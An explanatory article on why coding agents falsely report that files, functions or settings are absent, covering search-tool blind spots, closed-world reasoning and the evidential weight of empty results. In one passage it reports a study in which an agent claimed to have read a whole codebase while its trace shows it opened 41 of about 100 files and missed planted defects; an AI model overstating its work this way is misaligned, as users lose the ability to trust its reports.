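# False claims by coding agents that files, functions or settings do not exist

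## Absence claims and how coding agents look things up

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools to search and open a project's files, run commands and edit code. Programmers use these agents to change code and to answer questions about code they do not know well. Sometimes an agent reports that a file, function or setting does not exist when it does, because the agent either failed to find it or never looked.

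Suppose a user asks which setting limits how many times a program retries a failed request. The agent runs one text search for `retry_limit`, finds nothing, and answers that the project has no such setting. The project does have one, but it is called `maxAttempts` and is in a directory that the search tool skips. Either the different name or the skipped directory would have been enough to make the search miss it. The user may now add a second retry limit that conflicts with the existing one.

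### What there is to find in a software project

Most projects are kept in a repository, which is a folder, usually with many subfolders, and a record of the changes people have made to the files. The code in those files consists largely of functions, which are named pieces of code that each do one job, such as sending a request. Other code calls a function by name. A setting (or option) is a named value that changes how a program behaves without changing its code.

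Programs also use libraries, which are collections of functions that other people maintain. A package is a library in installable form, usually from a public registry. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions or requests that one piece of software offers to others. Libraries come out in numbered versions, and a new version may add, rename or remove functions, so "this function does not exist" can be true of version 2 but false of version 3.

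### From the question to the answer

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the main loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness sends the model the user's question, along with instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final message. A single question can lead to anywhere from zero to hundreds of tool calls.

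A coding agent can answer many questions about well-known libraries without looking anything up, because its model was trained on large amounts of text, much of it public code. If it doesn't look inside a private project, it can only guess from what such projects tend to look like. The search term `retry_limit` was a reasonable guess of this kind.

An agent that does look can list a directory, which shows the names of the files and folders in it but not what the files contain. Under the tool descriptions in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent should start with a listing when it explores a project's structure, and use other tools to match file names or search text. A listing may be incomplete. In *IDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in a programming environment, the listing tool automatically leaves out folders with names such as `dist` and `build`.

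Coding agents look things up mainly by text search, which programmers call grep, after an old Unix command. The agent supplies a pattern of characters, and the tool returns the places where that pattern occurs. Anthropic's *Tools reference* documents the version in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default it returns only the paths of matching files, not the matching lines, and it matches patterns within a single line. Grep checks only whether the characters occur in the files searched, so a search for `retry_limit` will not find `maxAttempts`, even though a person would see at once that the two could mean the same thing.

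File-name search, or glob, matches file names, not contents. The pattern `**/*config*` finds every file with "config" in its name, at any depth, and in the running example it might have found the right file without anyone guessing the setting's name. Glob and grep can also search different sets of files. According to Anthropic's documentation, grep in Claude Code skips files that the project's version-control system is set to ignore, while glob includes them by default.

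Reading a file lets an agent recognise relevant names it did not think to search for. An agent that opened the right file would see `maxAttempts` and very likely recognise it as the retry limit. But reading uses many tokens, so tools limit it. The code-search agent in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Execution for Efficient Code Localization* (2026) has three tools: grep, a glob that returns at most 100 paths, and a file reader that stops at 1,000 lines unless the agent asks for a particular range.

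Agents ration what they read because of the context window, which Bolin defines as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. A large repository does not fit in this window. Models also recall details less accurately as the text in front of them grows, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. Claude Code therefore loads files only when they seem relevant, using glob and grep to identify them. As a result, the model may never see a file that no search returns.

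The context window also affects what the agent retains of its own searches. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, this summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed early instructions. Some agents also hand searches to subagents, which are separate model sessions that return only a condensed account. In both cases, the agent could be left with "no retry setting found" but no record of the search term or the directories searched.

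An agent's final message is often the only part the user reads, and it can contradict the trace, which is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which an agent running Claude Fable 5 wrote that it had read "the full service source", roughly 100 files. The trace shows that it had opened only 41 of them. The agent reported none of the four defects that the researchers had planted, and three of the four files containing them were among the 59 it never opened. This single case doesn't show how often such false claims occur, but a user who read only the final message could reasonably have concluded that the agent had checked for those defects and found none.

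### Claims that something exists and claims that it does not

An absence claim is a statement that something does not exist, or is not present in a stated place. A false absence claim is one about something that does exist. A presence claim is a statement that something exists, and one example is enough to confirm it. For instance, the agent can point to the line with `maxAttempts`, and the user can check that line.

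| | The agent says it exists | The agent says it does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **It exists** | True presence claim: "`maxAttempts` limits retries" | False absence claim: "The project has no setting that limits retries" |
| **It does not exist** | Invented name: "Set `retry_limit` to 5" | True absence claim: "No setting is called `retry_limit`" |

Invented names are files, functions, packages or settings that a model mentions or uses although they do not exist. Researchers have studied them far more than false claims of absence. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) reports nonexistent library features in 8.1–40% of responses, mostly from older or small models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that 3.6–5.0% of the packages mentioned by five newer models were invented. False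 claims of absence often have no category of their own. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the false statements in coding agents' reasoning into four types. One covers references to a wrong or nonexistent object (11.3% of the confirmed errors), but none is specifically for denying an object that exists.

The two errors are more closely related than they look in the table, because an invented name used as a search term can help produce a false absence claim. The agent in the example guessed the name `retry_limit`. It was right that no setting has that name, but wrong to conclude that no setting does that job. Wang and colleagues give an example that could easily go the same way. An agent believed that a library had a field called `MaxConnIdleTime`, when the real name is `ConnMaxIdleTime`. If it had searched for the wrong name, it would have got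 an empty result (a search that ran and returned no matches), even though the field existed.

### The forms a denial takes

The simplest denials are claims that a named file, function or option does not exist in the project. In the forum thread *Agent can't find files*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes an agent that could not find existing files in a nested part of the project. A bug report on a Google forum, *[BUG/Windows] grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths*, describes a search tool that wrongly returns zero results for a function, after which the agent proceeds as if the function did not exist.

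Other absence claims concern things outside the repository. An agent may report that a library has no version 1.25 yet, or that a feature has no documentation. It cannot verify either claim from the files on the user's computer, and the correct answer may change from one week to the next.

"This code is unused" is also an absence claim. When said of a function, it means that nothing in the code uses it, and a user who believes the claim may delete the function. To support the claim, the agent has to look for every use. Claude Code can connect to a language server, a program that analyses code and can list all references to a function, but Anthropic notes that this tool stays inactive until the user installs a plugin for the language. Without the plugin, the agent has to rely on text search or on reading the code.

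The remaining form of absence claim is about past events, such as a claim that nobody ever sent a certain message or published a certain page. The essay *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* describes a case from a chat workspace in which someone asked an agent to verify an event. The agent searched, got zero results and told the person that the event had never happened, although it had. Claims about the past are harder to support than claims about the present, because even a complete listing of what exists today doesn't establish what existed last year.

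### Stated denials and silent assumptions

All of these are explicit statements, which a user can question. An agent may also make an absence claim only in its reasoning, which the user may never read. Wang and colleagues extracted about 191 checkable claims per task from the reasoning of four models, and 2.3% of those claims described how the existing code fell short of the task. That category includes bug locations as well as missing functionality, so the figure does not measure how common absence claims are.

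Sometimes an agent assumes, without saying so, that a function does not exist, and the only sign is a duplicate, such as a new function for reading dates in a project that already has one. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this behaviour on 75 chains of five tasks each in real Python libraries. Each task had a reference solution that called functions already in the repository, but the instructions never named those functions, so the agent had to find them. The best of eight combinations of model and harness failed to use 24.3% of those functions. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the chains contained at least one function whose logic the agent had largely rewritten instead of calling it.

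Not all of this should be counted as silent denial. Ma and colleagues recorded whether the agent had opened any line of each function during the task. Where it had not, it may well have worked as if the function did not exist. This could have happened often, since agents read on average 83.6% of the relevant repository functions in the first task and only 35.4% in the fifth. But the agents also bypassed functions they had written in earlier tasks. They had read nearly all of these, and the instructions listed them by name, yet the agents reused only 67.0–86.4% of them, depending on the combination. When an agent has just read a function and still writes another one, the cause is something other than a belief that the function is absent.

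### Where the error comes in

A coding agent can falsely claim that something does not exist because its search missed it. The search term may have been wrong, the tool may have skipped a directory, or the output may have been cut off early. The retry example is an error of this kind, which a better search would have prevented.

An agent can also make a false absence claim without searching. The model then answers from memory, which may be out of date or may never have included the project. Improving the search tool does not prevent these errors, because the agent does not call it.

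The search may also work as intended but cover only some of the relevant places, and the agent then draws a conclusion about all of them. In that case, the inference needs correcting. These causes can combine. In the retry example, the agent searched badly and then claimed more than its one search could support. If it had answered that `retry_limit` does not occur in the directories it searched, the answer would have been true despite the poor search.

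People make the same inference. In the first three versions of the study of invented packages, Churilov checked the names that models produced against lists of existing packages from 2025. The models had produced the names in April 2026, so the lists lacked every package registered in between. In November 2026, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and found that 161 of those the earlier versions had counted as invented belonged to packages that already existed when the models named them.

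## What an empty search result proves

One line with `maxAttempts` is enough to prove that a retry setting exists, but proving that none exists requires checking every place where one could be. If a search finds no match in 900 of a project's 1,000 files, a retry setting could still be in the other 100.

An empty result proves only that one tool, given one pattern, found no match in the files it examined. Concluding that "the project has no retry setting" requires a further premise, that the search would have found the setting if there were one. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have studied that premise for decades. Their examples are mostly databases, timetables and news reports, but the reasoning also applies to code.

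### Closed and open worlds

An airline's database lists only the flights that exist. Someone who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse on Air Canada flight 103 will conclude that the flight does not go there. Reiter (1977) gives this example in *On Closed World Data Bases* and calls the rule behind it the closed-world assumption, meaning that anything the database neither states nor implies is taken to be false. Under the open-world assumption, a fact missing from the database is unknown.

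Reiter illustrates the difference with a database of four teachers and three students. Teacher a teaches students A and B, teacher b teaches B, teacher c teaches C, and teacher d has no entry. Under the open-world assumption, a search for teachers who do not teach B returns no names, because no entry proves that any teacher doesn't teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns c and d, which is the answer most people would expect. The closed-world assumption also saves work, because without it someone would have to record all 12 possible pairs of teacher and student, eight of them negative facts, instead of only the four positive ones.

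But the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If the person who keeps the database does not know whether teacher a teaches student C, the rule still gives the answer "no". Reiter thought most applications met this condition. An airline's records of its own flights probably do. A coding agent that has run one or two text searches is much further from total knowledge of the codebase.

The closed-world assumption can also lead to contradictions. Suppose a database contains only the statement that a or b has a certain property. It contains no proof that a has it and no proof that b has it, so the assumption implies that neither does, which contradicts the statement. (Reiter proved that this cannot happen when a database consists only of plain facts and if-then rules with a single conclusion.) A coding agent could easily contradict itself in the same way. If a program visibly stops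 after three tries, something in the configuration or the code must limit the retries. An agent that searches both and finds no limit should conclude that one of its searches missed something.

A related rule, negation as failure, lets a program answer queries without storing negative facts. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes the rule: the program may infer not-P if every possible proof of P fails, so one failed attempt is not enough. Clark also showed that the rule yields only denials that follow from the "completed" database, in which the stored entries count as the full definition of each relation. A text search for `retry_limit` that finds nothing is one failed attempt to prove that the project has a retry setting, and nobody has declared the searched files to be a full list of the project's settings.

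Neither assumption works well in every case. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) covers knowledge bases, which are large collections of facts such as Wikidata. It points out that a strict open-world assumption never allows the answer "no", while a closed-world assumption gives "no" wherever a fact is missing. The practical course is to treat some parts of a knowledge base as closed and others as open, which requires defining completeness for one query at a time. A knowledge base is complete for a query if the query returns the same facts as it would from an ideal knowledge base containing every true fact in the domain.

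In the survey's running example, the entry on Marie Curie lists two awards. If she won 37, the entry holds only about 5.4% of them, so an award's absence from it is very weak evidence that she did not win it. But if the entry's list of people she advised is complete, Louis de Broglie's absence from that list means she did not advise him. An entry can thus be complete on one subject and incomplete on another, and so can a repository.

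The definition also depends on a clear question. Razniewski and colleagues note that nobody could write a complete list of Albert Einstein's hobbies, because it is unclear whether going for a walk counts as one. The phrase "a setting that limits retries" is also unclear, though less so. A fixed number in the code might count, and so might a time limit that stops the program after its third try. Until the user and the agent agree on what counts, no search can establish that no such setting exists.

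### When a repository counts as closed

A 1990s software agent that issued UNIX commands handled this better than many current agents might. The agent, described in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994), kept one store of facts and a second store recording which kinds of facts it knew completely. To find out whether a file was in a directory, it first looked in the store of facts. If it found no record of the file there, it checked the second store. It answered "false" if it had complete knowledge of the directory and "unknown" otherwise.

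The agent gained complete knowledge by running suitable commands. After running `ls -a`, which lists every file in a directory, including hidden ones, it could treat any file name not listed as absent from that directory. Golden and colleagues stress that this is not a closed-world assumption, because the agent has run a command that lists everything in the directory.

A coding agent can settle some questions with little work. A full listing of a folder shows whether it directly contains a file called `retry.yaml`, but not what is in its subfolders or inside its files. If the listing tool leaves out folders such as `build`, the listing shows nothing about those folders. A text search shows whether the characters `retry_limit` occur in a fixed version of the project if it reads every file in full and returns every match.

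None of this shows whether the project has a retry setting under another name. To find out, the agent needs a complete list of the settings and has to consider what each one does. If the program declares all its settings in one file and rejects any others, reading that whole file is enough. Otherwise, a count can help. If the program prints at startup that it has loaded 42 settings and the agent has found 42, its list is complete. Razniewski and colleagues describe the same check for knowledge bases. They also describe a riskier shortcut, which is to assume that if one answer is on record, there are no others. This works well for facts such as a person's birthplace but badly for spouses. In code, it would be safe for a project's current version number but unsafe for the places that call a function, since finding one caller is weak evidence about whether there are more.

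An agent's complete knowledge of a directory can also become incomplete. In Golden and colleagues' system, an agent that knows the length of every file in a directory loses that complete knowledge when a file of unknown length is added or when it compresses one of the files. It keeps that knowledge when a file is removed. Their planning method assumed that nothing else changed the files without the agent noticing. The working agent relaxed this assumption by giving its beliefs expiry dates. A coding agent shares its files with the user, build programs and sometimes other agents, so the results of a complete search may be out of date an hour later.

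Whether missing evidence justifies a "no" also depends on the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on the rule that "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete and covers the question's full scope.

### From an empty result to a probability

Most searches fall short of closure, but an empty result can still make it less likely that the thing exists. How much less depends on search recall, the probability that the search returns the thing if it exists. If the project has a retry setting, a search with recall 0.8 comes back empty with probability 0.2. If the project has no such setting, the search comes back empty every time, provided the tool never returns a false match. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

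**odds that it exists after an empty result = prior odds × (1 − search recall)**

The odds are the probability that the thing exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.6 that the project has a retry setting, because programs that retry requests often do. The prior odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. An empty result from a search with recall 0.8 reduces them to 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which is a probability of 0.3 / 1.3, or about 0.23. An agent that now says "no such setting" will be wrong almost one time in four. A second, independent search with the same recall reduces the odds to 0.06 and the probability to about 0.06. But if the search skips the directory where the setting would be, its recall is zero and the probability stays at 0.6, even though the agent sees the same empty result.

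The starting probability matters as much as the search:

| Before searching | Prior | After one search, recall 0.8 | After two independent searches | After a search blind to the directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user half remembers an odd option from another program | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Programs of this kind often have such a setting | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| The user says they changed the setting last week | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

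In the last row, the setting still has almost a 50% chance of existing after two good searches have failed to find it. An agent that contradicts a user's clear memory after one empty result is trusting its search too much.

At one extreme is the closed world, where the search has a recall of 1 and an empty result reduces the odds that the item exists to zero. The open world is the other extreme, with a recall of 0, so an empty result doesn't change the odds.

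Multiplying once for each search is correct only if the searches are independent, meaning that a miss by the first does not make a miss by the second more likely. Repeating the same text search on unchanged files is not independent at all, since it returns the same result. Searching for `retryLimit` after `retry_limit` is only slightly better, because both searches would miss `maxAttempts` and skip the same directory. Listing the configuration files and reading them comes closer to an independent check.

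The recall of 0.8 is an assumption, and an agent rarely knows the true figure. It could estimate recall with a method biologists use to count the fish in a pond. In an example from Razniewski and colleagues, a biologist catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. The next day 40% of the catch has marks, so the first catch probably took about 40% of the fish, which puts the total at about 17, close to the actual 18. Similarly, if an agent finds ten settings by reading files, and text search had found four of them, text search has a recall of about 0.4 for settings of that kind. This recall estimate is too high if both methods tend to miss the same items, for instance because both skip the same directory.

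### Why repeating a search stops helping

More searches cannot reduce the probability of missing an existing setting below the probability that they all share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tool does not search the place where the setting would be. If it does search there, each search with a new term finds an existing setting with probability 0.8. The probability that *n* searches all miss an existing setting is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ, which quickly approaches 0.1 as *n* grows.

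Starting again from a 0.6 probability that the setting exists, one empty search lowers it to about 0.30, two to 0.17 and three to 0.14. More searches with this tool cannot lower it below about 0.13 (odds of 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15), because in nearly all the remaining cases where the setting exists, the tool cannot find it.

To reduce the remaining doubt about an empty result, the agent has to use a different tool or test whether the current one can find items of that kind. It can test the tool with a positive control, which is a search for an item it already knows exists. Suppose a text search for `retry_limit` finds nothing, but the agent has opened a file in the configuration directory and seen a setting called `timeout`. It can then run the same search for `timeout`. If the search misses it, the empty result for `retry_limit` is not evidence that the setting doesn't exist. If the search finds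 it, the tool can search at least that file, and is much less likely to be skipping the whole directory.

How far the floor drops depends on how often a blind tool would pass the control. If a blind tool would never pass, a pass rules out blindness and the floor falls to zero. If it would pass one time in five, a pass reduces the chance of blindness from 10% to about 2% (0.02 / 0.92), and the floor falls from 0.13 to about 0.03. If it would always pass, a pass provides no information and the floor stays at 0.13.

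The last case arises whenever the control leaves out the part of the query that is in doubt. For example, a control in the main source folder does not test whether the search skips a configuration folder. In the Windows bug report on the Google forum, a search wrongly returned zero results when the agent gave absolute file paths (full paths from the top of the disk), so a control with a relative path would not have tested the fault. The agent should also learn of the known item by some means other than the search it is testing, because any item it found with text search must be somewhere that text search looks.

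Even a good control search only tests whether the search tool works, not whether the agent chose a suitable search term. Finding `timeout` by searching for its real name does not show that `retry_limit` was a sensible guess for another setting. To test its guessing, the agent could take several settings it has already read about, list the names it would have tried for them, and count how often those names would have matched.

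### Arguments from ignorance

The formula above suggests that logic textbooks have long been too harsh in treating "nobody has shown that it exists, so it does not" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Some psychologists and philosophers agree. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the textbook examples are weak arguments, not unsound ones. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares two cases. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a poor argument, because such a proof would be hard to find even if there were no ghosts. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" can be a good argument if researchers ran tests that would have revealed them.

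Their account also explains why a claim that something exists usually has stronger support than a claim that it doesn't. They compare a test's sensitivity, which corresponds to search recall, with its selectivity, the probability of a negative result when the thing is absent. If presence and absence are equally likely beforehand, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one when selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Text search normally meets these conditions. It often misses things that are there but seldom returns a match for something that isn't, although it can turn up an old comment about a setting that someone has since removed.

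People seem to reason roughly along these lines. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff to rate how convincing they found arguments, from 0 to 10. Positive arguments scored slightly higher than negative ones (4.53 against 4.27), but the gap between reliable and unreliable sources was much larger (5.58 against 3.21). The ratings don't show whether people's judgments were right, but they suggest that a user will give a denial more weight when the agent seems reliable, regardless of how good its search was.

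Hahn and colleagues also treat closure as a matter of degree. If the organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming", this is weak evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has replied yet, but strong evidence if everyone has. On this view, there is no fixed point at which an empty result justifies answering "no", so the agent must decide whether the remaining chance of error is low enough for the purpose. A 6% chance may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a duplicate setting, but not when the user is about to delete a function.

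The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examines the same inference with a focus on the source, in work that includes *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (Goldberg, 2011). Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) report in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* that Goldberg sets five conditions for a belief formed this way to be reliable enough to count as knowledge if it is true. A source on the subject must exist, it must cover the subject reliably, enough time must have passed for news to arrive, the source must have been silent, and the believer must have been in a position to notice a report.

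An agent may conclude that a library has no retry option because the official reference does not mention one. This inference is sound if the reference reliably lists every option, its maintainers have had time to update it since the last release, and the agent has read all the relevant pages for the right version. An agent relying on its model's memory cannot soundly draw the same conclusion about a library released after the model was trained, because even thorough training could not have covered it.

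Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that when a source covers a subject well enough, the lack of adequate evidence for a claim is itself adequate evidence against it. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose 2009 article they cite, requires less of the source and draws a weaker conclusion. He compares how probable the lack of evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Fossils rarely form, so the failure to find an intermediate fossil counts only a little against common ancestry. Similarly, if a search has a recall of 0.1, meaning it would find an existing file only 10% of the time, an empty result lowers the probability that the file exists only from 0.6 to 0.57. This comparison measures the strength of the evidence but does not by itself justify answering "no".

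Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence counts only when researchers had a high expectation of finding something. Brewer argues that scientists who study the distant past routinely use missing evidence without such an expectation, and that they are justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The formula has no such threshold, so the objection doesn't apply to it, but a coding agent could still use a weak empty result as the basis for a working hypothesis. For example, it could assume that no setting limits the retries, infer that the limit must be a fixed number in the code, and look for that number. If it finds `maxAttempts` there instead, the hypothesis was wrong but still led the agent to the setting. A weak empty result therefore justifies searching further, but not telling the user that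 the setting doesn't exist.

### Absence from the results, from the record and from history

An agent may have good grounds for one absence claim and then state a larger one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, separate three such claims. Their subject is not code but the checking of records of automated actions, such as disabling an account, and they offer a logical model with constructed cases, not an experiment. The distinction applies to a repository with little change:

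| Scope | In the retry example | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved results | "My search for `retry_limit` returned nothing" | A search that ran properly |
| Searchable record | "No file in the current version of the project sets a retry limit" | Good reason to think the search covered every relevant file and form of the setting, with every possible match ruled out |
| History | "The project has never had a retry limit" | A record of earlier versions from which nothing relevant has disappeared |

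Reporting that a search found no suitable record leaves open whether one exists, because the search may have missed it. To claim that none exists, Wu and colleagues require a justified account of which sources the search covered, how far back they go and how well the search index covers them. They also require a decision on every candidate. If a coding agent has seen a setting called `attempts` but has not checked what it does, it cannot yet say that the project has no retry limit, even if it has searched every file.

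A record's absence today does not show that it never arrived, because it may have arrived on time and since passed its retention limit. To show that it never arrived, the checker needs either a log of arrivals or assurance that nobody has removed anything. Similarly, a record's presence today does not show that it arrived on time. In Wu and colleagues' constructed cases, a late record fills the present gap, but it still missed its deadline. In a repository, the version history can often provide evidence of what existed earlier, but some copies contain only the most recent version, and people can rewrite the history. A chat workspace may delete old messages automatically. An agent that searches such a workspace thoroughly and finds nothing can report that the message is not there now, but it cannot tell from the search whether anyone ever sent it.

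## How a search misses code that exists

A search for the retry setting can fail because the tool skips the file, the pattern does not match the text, or the match never reaches the model. The agent often can't tell which happened, since the output is usually the same short line, such as "No matches found".

| Stage | How the search misses `maxAttempts` | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the files | The setting is in a folder that the tool skips | No matches |
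| Using an index | The index is older than the file | No matches, or only some of them |
| Writing the query | The agent searches for `retry_limit` or `maxattempts` | No matches |
| Returning the output | The match is number 140 and the tool returns 100 | A long list without the setting |
| Reading the code | The program puts the name together while it runs | No matches, although the tool worked correctly |

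Some missed results are silent failures, in which a tool call goes wrong but returns something that looks like a normal answer. In others, the tool works as documented, but the agent doesn't account for that behavior. Most known cases come from bug reports and forum threads, which show that a failure can happen but not how often it does. The tool's developer has confirmed the fault in some cases, while others rest on one user's account.

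### Files and folders that the tool skips

Several coding agents, including Claude Code, can search with ripgrep, a fast relative of grep. ripgrep's *User Guide* lists what the program leaves out by default when it searches a folder:

- files that match a pattern in a `.gitignore` file, which programmers use to keep files out of version control, or in a similar file called `.ignore` or `.rgignore`
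- hidden files and folders
- binary files, which ripgrep recognises by a byte with the value zero
- anything behind a symbolic link, which is an entry that points to a file or folder elsewhere

These defaults suit a programmer who doesn't want matches from logs and compiled programs, but they can mislead an agent that is about to say that something doesn't exist. Many projects keep local settings in a file called `.env`, which a default search skips because it is hidden and usually also because it is ignored. Installed packages are often in an ignored folder or outside the project, so a search for a library function's definition can find nothing even though the program calls that function. In ripgrep, `-u` turns off the ignore rules, `-uu` also includes hidden files, and `-uuu` adds binary files. Following symbolic links requires a separate option, `--follow`.

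ripgrep applies the ignore patterns as written, even to files that someone has added to version control anyway. In the GitHub discussion *gitignore interpretation differs between ripgrep and Git*, a reply describes this as expected and rules out a change. A file can therefore be an official part of the project and still be missing from every default search.

In a proposed fix for RTK, a program that shortens command output for coding agents, BadassBison (2026) reports on a single session that ran 1,633 commands through RTK in a repository of about 83,000 files. By this user's count, about ten searches returned "0 matches" for files that existed, because ripgrep had skipped ignored files. These results led to wrong conclusions.

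Tools also differ in whether they search an ignored file or folder when the agent gives its path. Claude Code's Grep tool will search an ignored file if the model passes its path directly, according to Anthropic. One Cursor user reported in *Glob and Grep tools cannot search gitignored directories* that text search found nothing in an ignored folder even when given the folder's path, while Cursor's semantic search, which looks for related meaning, worked there. The same agent may also behave differently from one computer to another. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code now leaves out its Grep and Glob tools by default, and the model runs `find` and `grep` commands instead.

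File-name searches can also miss files that exist. In *Glob is not a replacement for find*, a Cursor user describes a folder in which the agent's Glob tool found none of the PDF, PNG or ZIP files, although all were under version control. A control search for `.properties` files returned the expected files from that folder. This showed that the tool could search the folder, but did not test whether it could find PDF, PNG or ZIP files there.

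If a search skips symbolic links and `README.md` is one, the agent may conclude that the file doesn't exist and create it. Writing to a link normally changes the file it points to, so the agent could overwrite an existing file.

### Repositories inside repositories

Large projects often include other repositories as subfolders, which Git calls submodules if the outer repository registers them. In early 2026, Cursor's built-in search could not reach files in submodules.

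The problem first appeared in a forum report from late February, *Agent grep / glob returning zero results* (2026). Listing a submodule's folder showed its files, but grep and glob found none of them. Cursor staff suspected that ripgrep was treating the contents as ignored. In March, *Agent can't find files* described an agent that repeatedly stopped because it could not find a file, such as `useSwapTransaction.js`. Rebuilding the search index did not help, but the agent continued once the user attached the file to the conversation. When the user mentioned that the file was in a nested submodule, staff confirmed that both search tools were known to treat submodule contents as ignored and return nothing. They suggested a standing instruction telling the agent to search with terminal commands instead.

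The fault also affected repositories that were not registered as submodules. In *Sub-repos are ignored in Cursor index* (2026), a user called gregc put the text `NEEDLE_MARKER` in two files, one in an outer repository and one in an unregistered repository inside it, and asked the agent to find it. Cursor's search returned only the outer file, without a warning. Running ripgrep from the terminal found both, and so did Cursor's own tool when the agent gave it the inner file's exact path. A partial result like this is harder to doubt than an empty one, because the search appears to have worked.

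An ignore file in a git repository above the project can also hide code from a search. The user in *Agent Grep and Glob tools return zero results for all calls* had a repository in the home folder, with an ignore file that excluded nearly everything. Cursor's search tools found nothing in any project under that folder. When the user copied a project outside the home folder, the search worked.

OpenAI's Codex had a related fault in the menu from which users pick a file to mention, not in the agent's own search. *fix(core): scope file search gitignore to repository context* (fcoury, 2026) describes how a broad ignore file in a parent folder hid valid files such as `package.json` from that menu. Typing the path by hand still worked. OpenAI merged the fix in March 2026. Anthropic fixed a similar fault in Claude Code's VS Code extension, where an ignore pattern containing a comma could hide whole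 file types.

The code may also be somewhere the agent has not opened. In *Antigravity cannot find the functions (0 results)* (OlwenTh), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports empty results for functions that a manual search finds, in a project with several parts. Someone replied on the forum that the agent mainly indexes the active root folder, and suggested listing the other folders in a workspace file. The code may also be on another branch, which is a parallel version of the project. A working folder normally holds the files of one branch, so a text search there cannot find a function that a colleague added on another. An agent reviewing a proposed change might also search a copy of the project from before the change, which lacks the new function.

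### Indexes that are out of date or missing

Some tools look the pattern up in an index, a prepared record of which text occurs where, instead of reading the files at search time. This is faster, but the results are correct only if the index is complete and up to date.

Cursor's index failed in worktrees, which are extra working copies of a repository that let an agent work on one branch without disturbing another. PietroG (2026), in *Agent's Grep/Glob tools silently return zero results inside any Cursor-managed Worktree*, found that searches that gave correct matches in an ordinary copy gave "No matches found" in a worktree, whatever the pattern. Waiting more than 15 minutes made no difference, and subagents got the same empty results. The agent could still read the files and find the text with grep in the terminal.

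PietroG reports that agents went on as if the code did not exist and proposed duplicate implementations. Cursor staff confirmed the bug and said they planned to give each worktree its own index folder. They also planned to have the indexer report when it was not ready, so that the tools would search the files directly instead of returning zero results.

Other reports fit this pattern but are weaker evidence for it. In the thread about the home-folder repository, staff also said that an outdated index can cause empty results. In *Index Repositories for Instant Grep is broken*, a user describes an agent that could not find a single word while Cursor's index option was on, although ripgrep worked from the terminal.

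A search may fail because the search program itself is missing. *Agent Grep & Glob tools return empty for every query* reports that Cursor's Grep tool began to work as soon as the user installed ripgrep, which suggests that Grep had not been using the copy supplied with Cursor. But Glob still didn't work, and both tools failed after a restart and an update, so a missing program cannot be the whole explanation.

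### Queries that do not match the text

Even a search of every file finds only what the query describes. The search in the retry example fails because the agent and the programmer chose different words. *Known Issues & Limitations*, a list kept for a small code-search tool, describes a similar case in which a user asked about "sending messages" and the tool searched for "message", but the code used other terms. In another case on the list, a user asked how the program CodeQL handles function definitions in JavaScript. The tool searched the JavaScript files that CodeQL was analysing, not CodeQL's own code, and found none of the relevant passages.

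A search can miss code because of small differences in how it is written. A case-sensitive search for `maxattempts` misses `maxAttempts`. Ignoring case solves that problem, but the search still misses `max_attempts` because of the underscore. A line-by-line search can also miss a function call split over two lines.

Search patterns are usually regular expressions, where some characters have special meanings. To find `interface{}` in a Go program, an agent using Claude Code's Grep tool has to write `interface\{\}`. If it leaves out the backslashes, the tool's search program, ripgrep, may reject the pattern. A valid pattern that means something else is a worse mistake, because the tool reports no error. For example, `limits[0]` matches the text `limits0` and not `limits[0]`, because square brackets match any one of the characters inside them.

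According to Anthropic, the Grep tool in versions of Claude Code before 2.1.208 returned "No files found" when ripgrep rejected the search pattern, even if the text was in the files. A mistake in the query therefore produced the same output as a genuine absence. Since version 2.1.208, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.208* (2026) dates to July 13, 2026, the tool has returned ripgrep's error message so that the model can correct the pattern.

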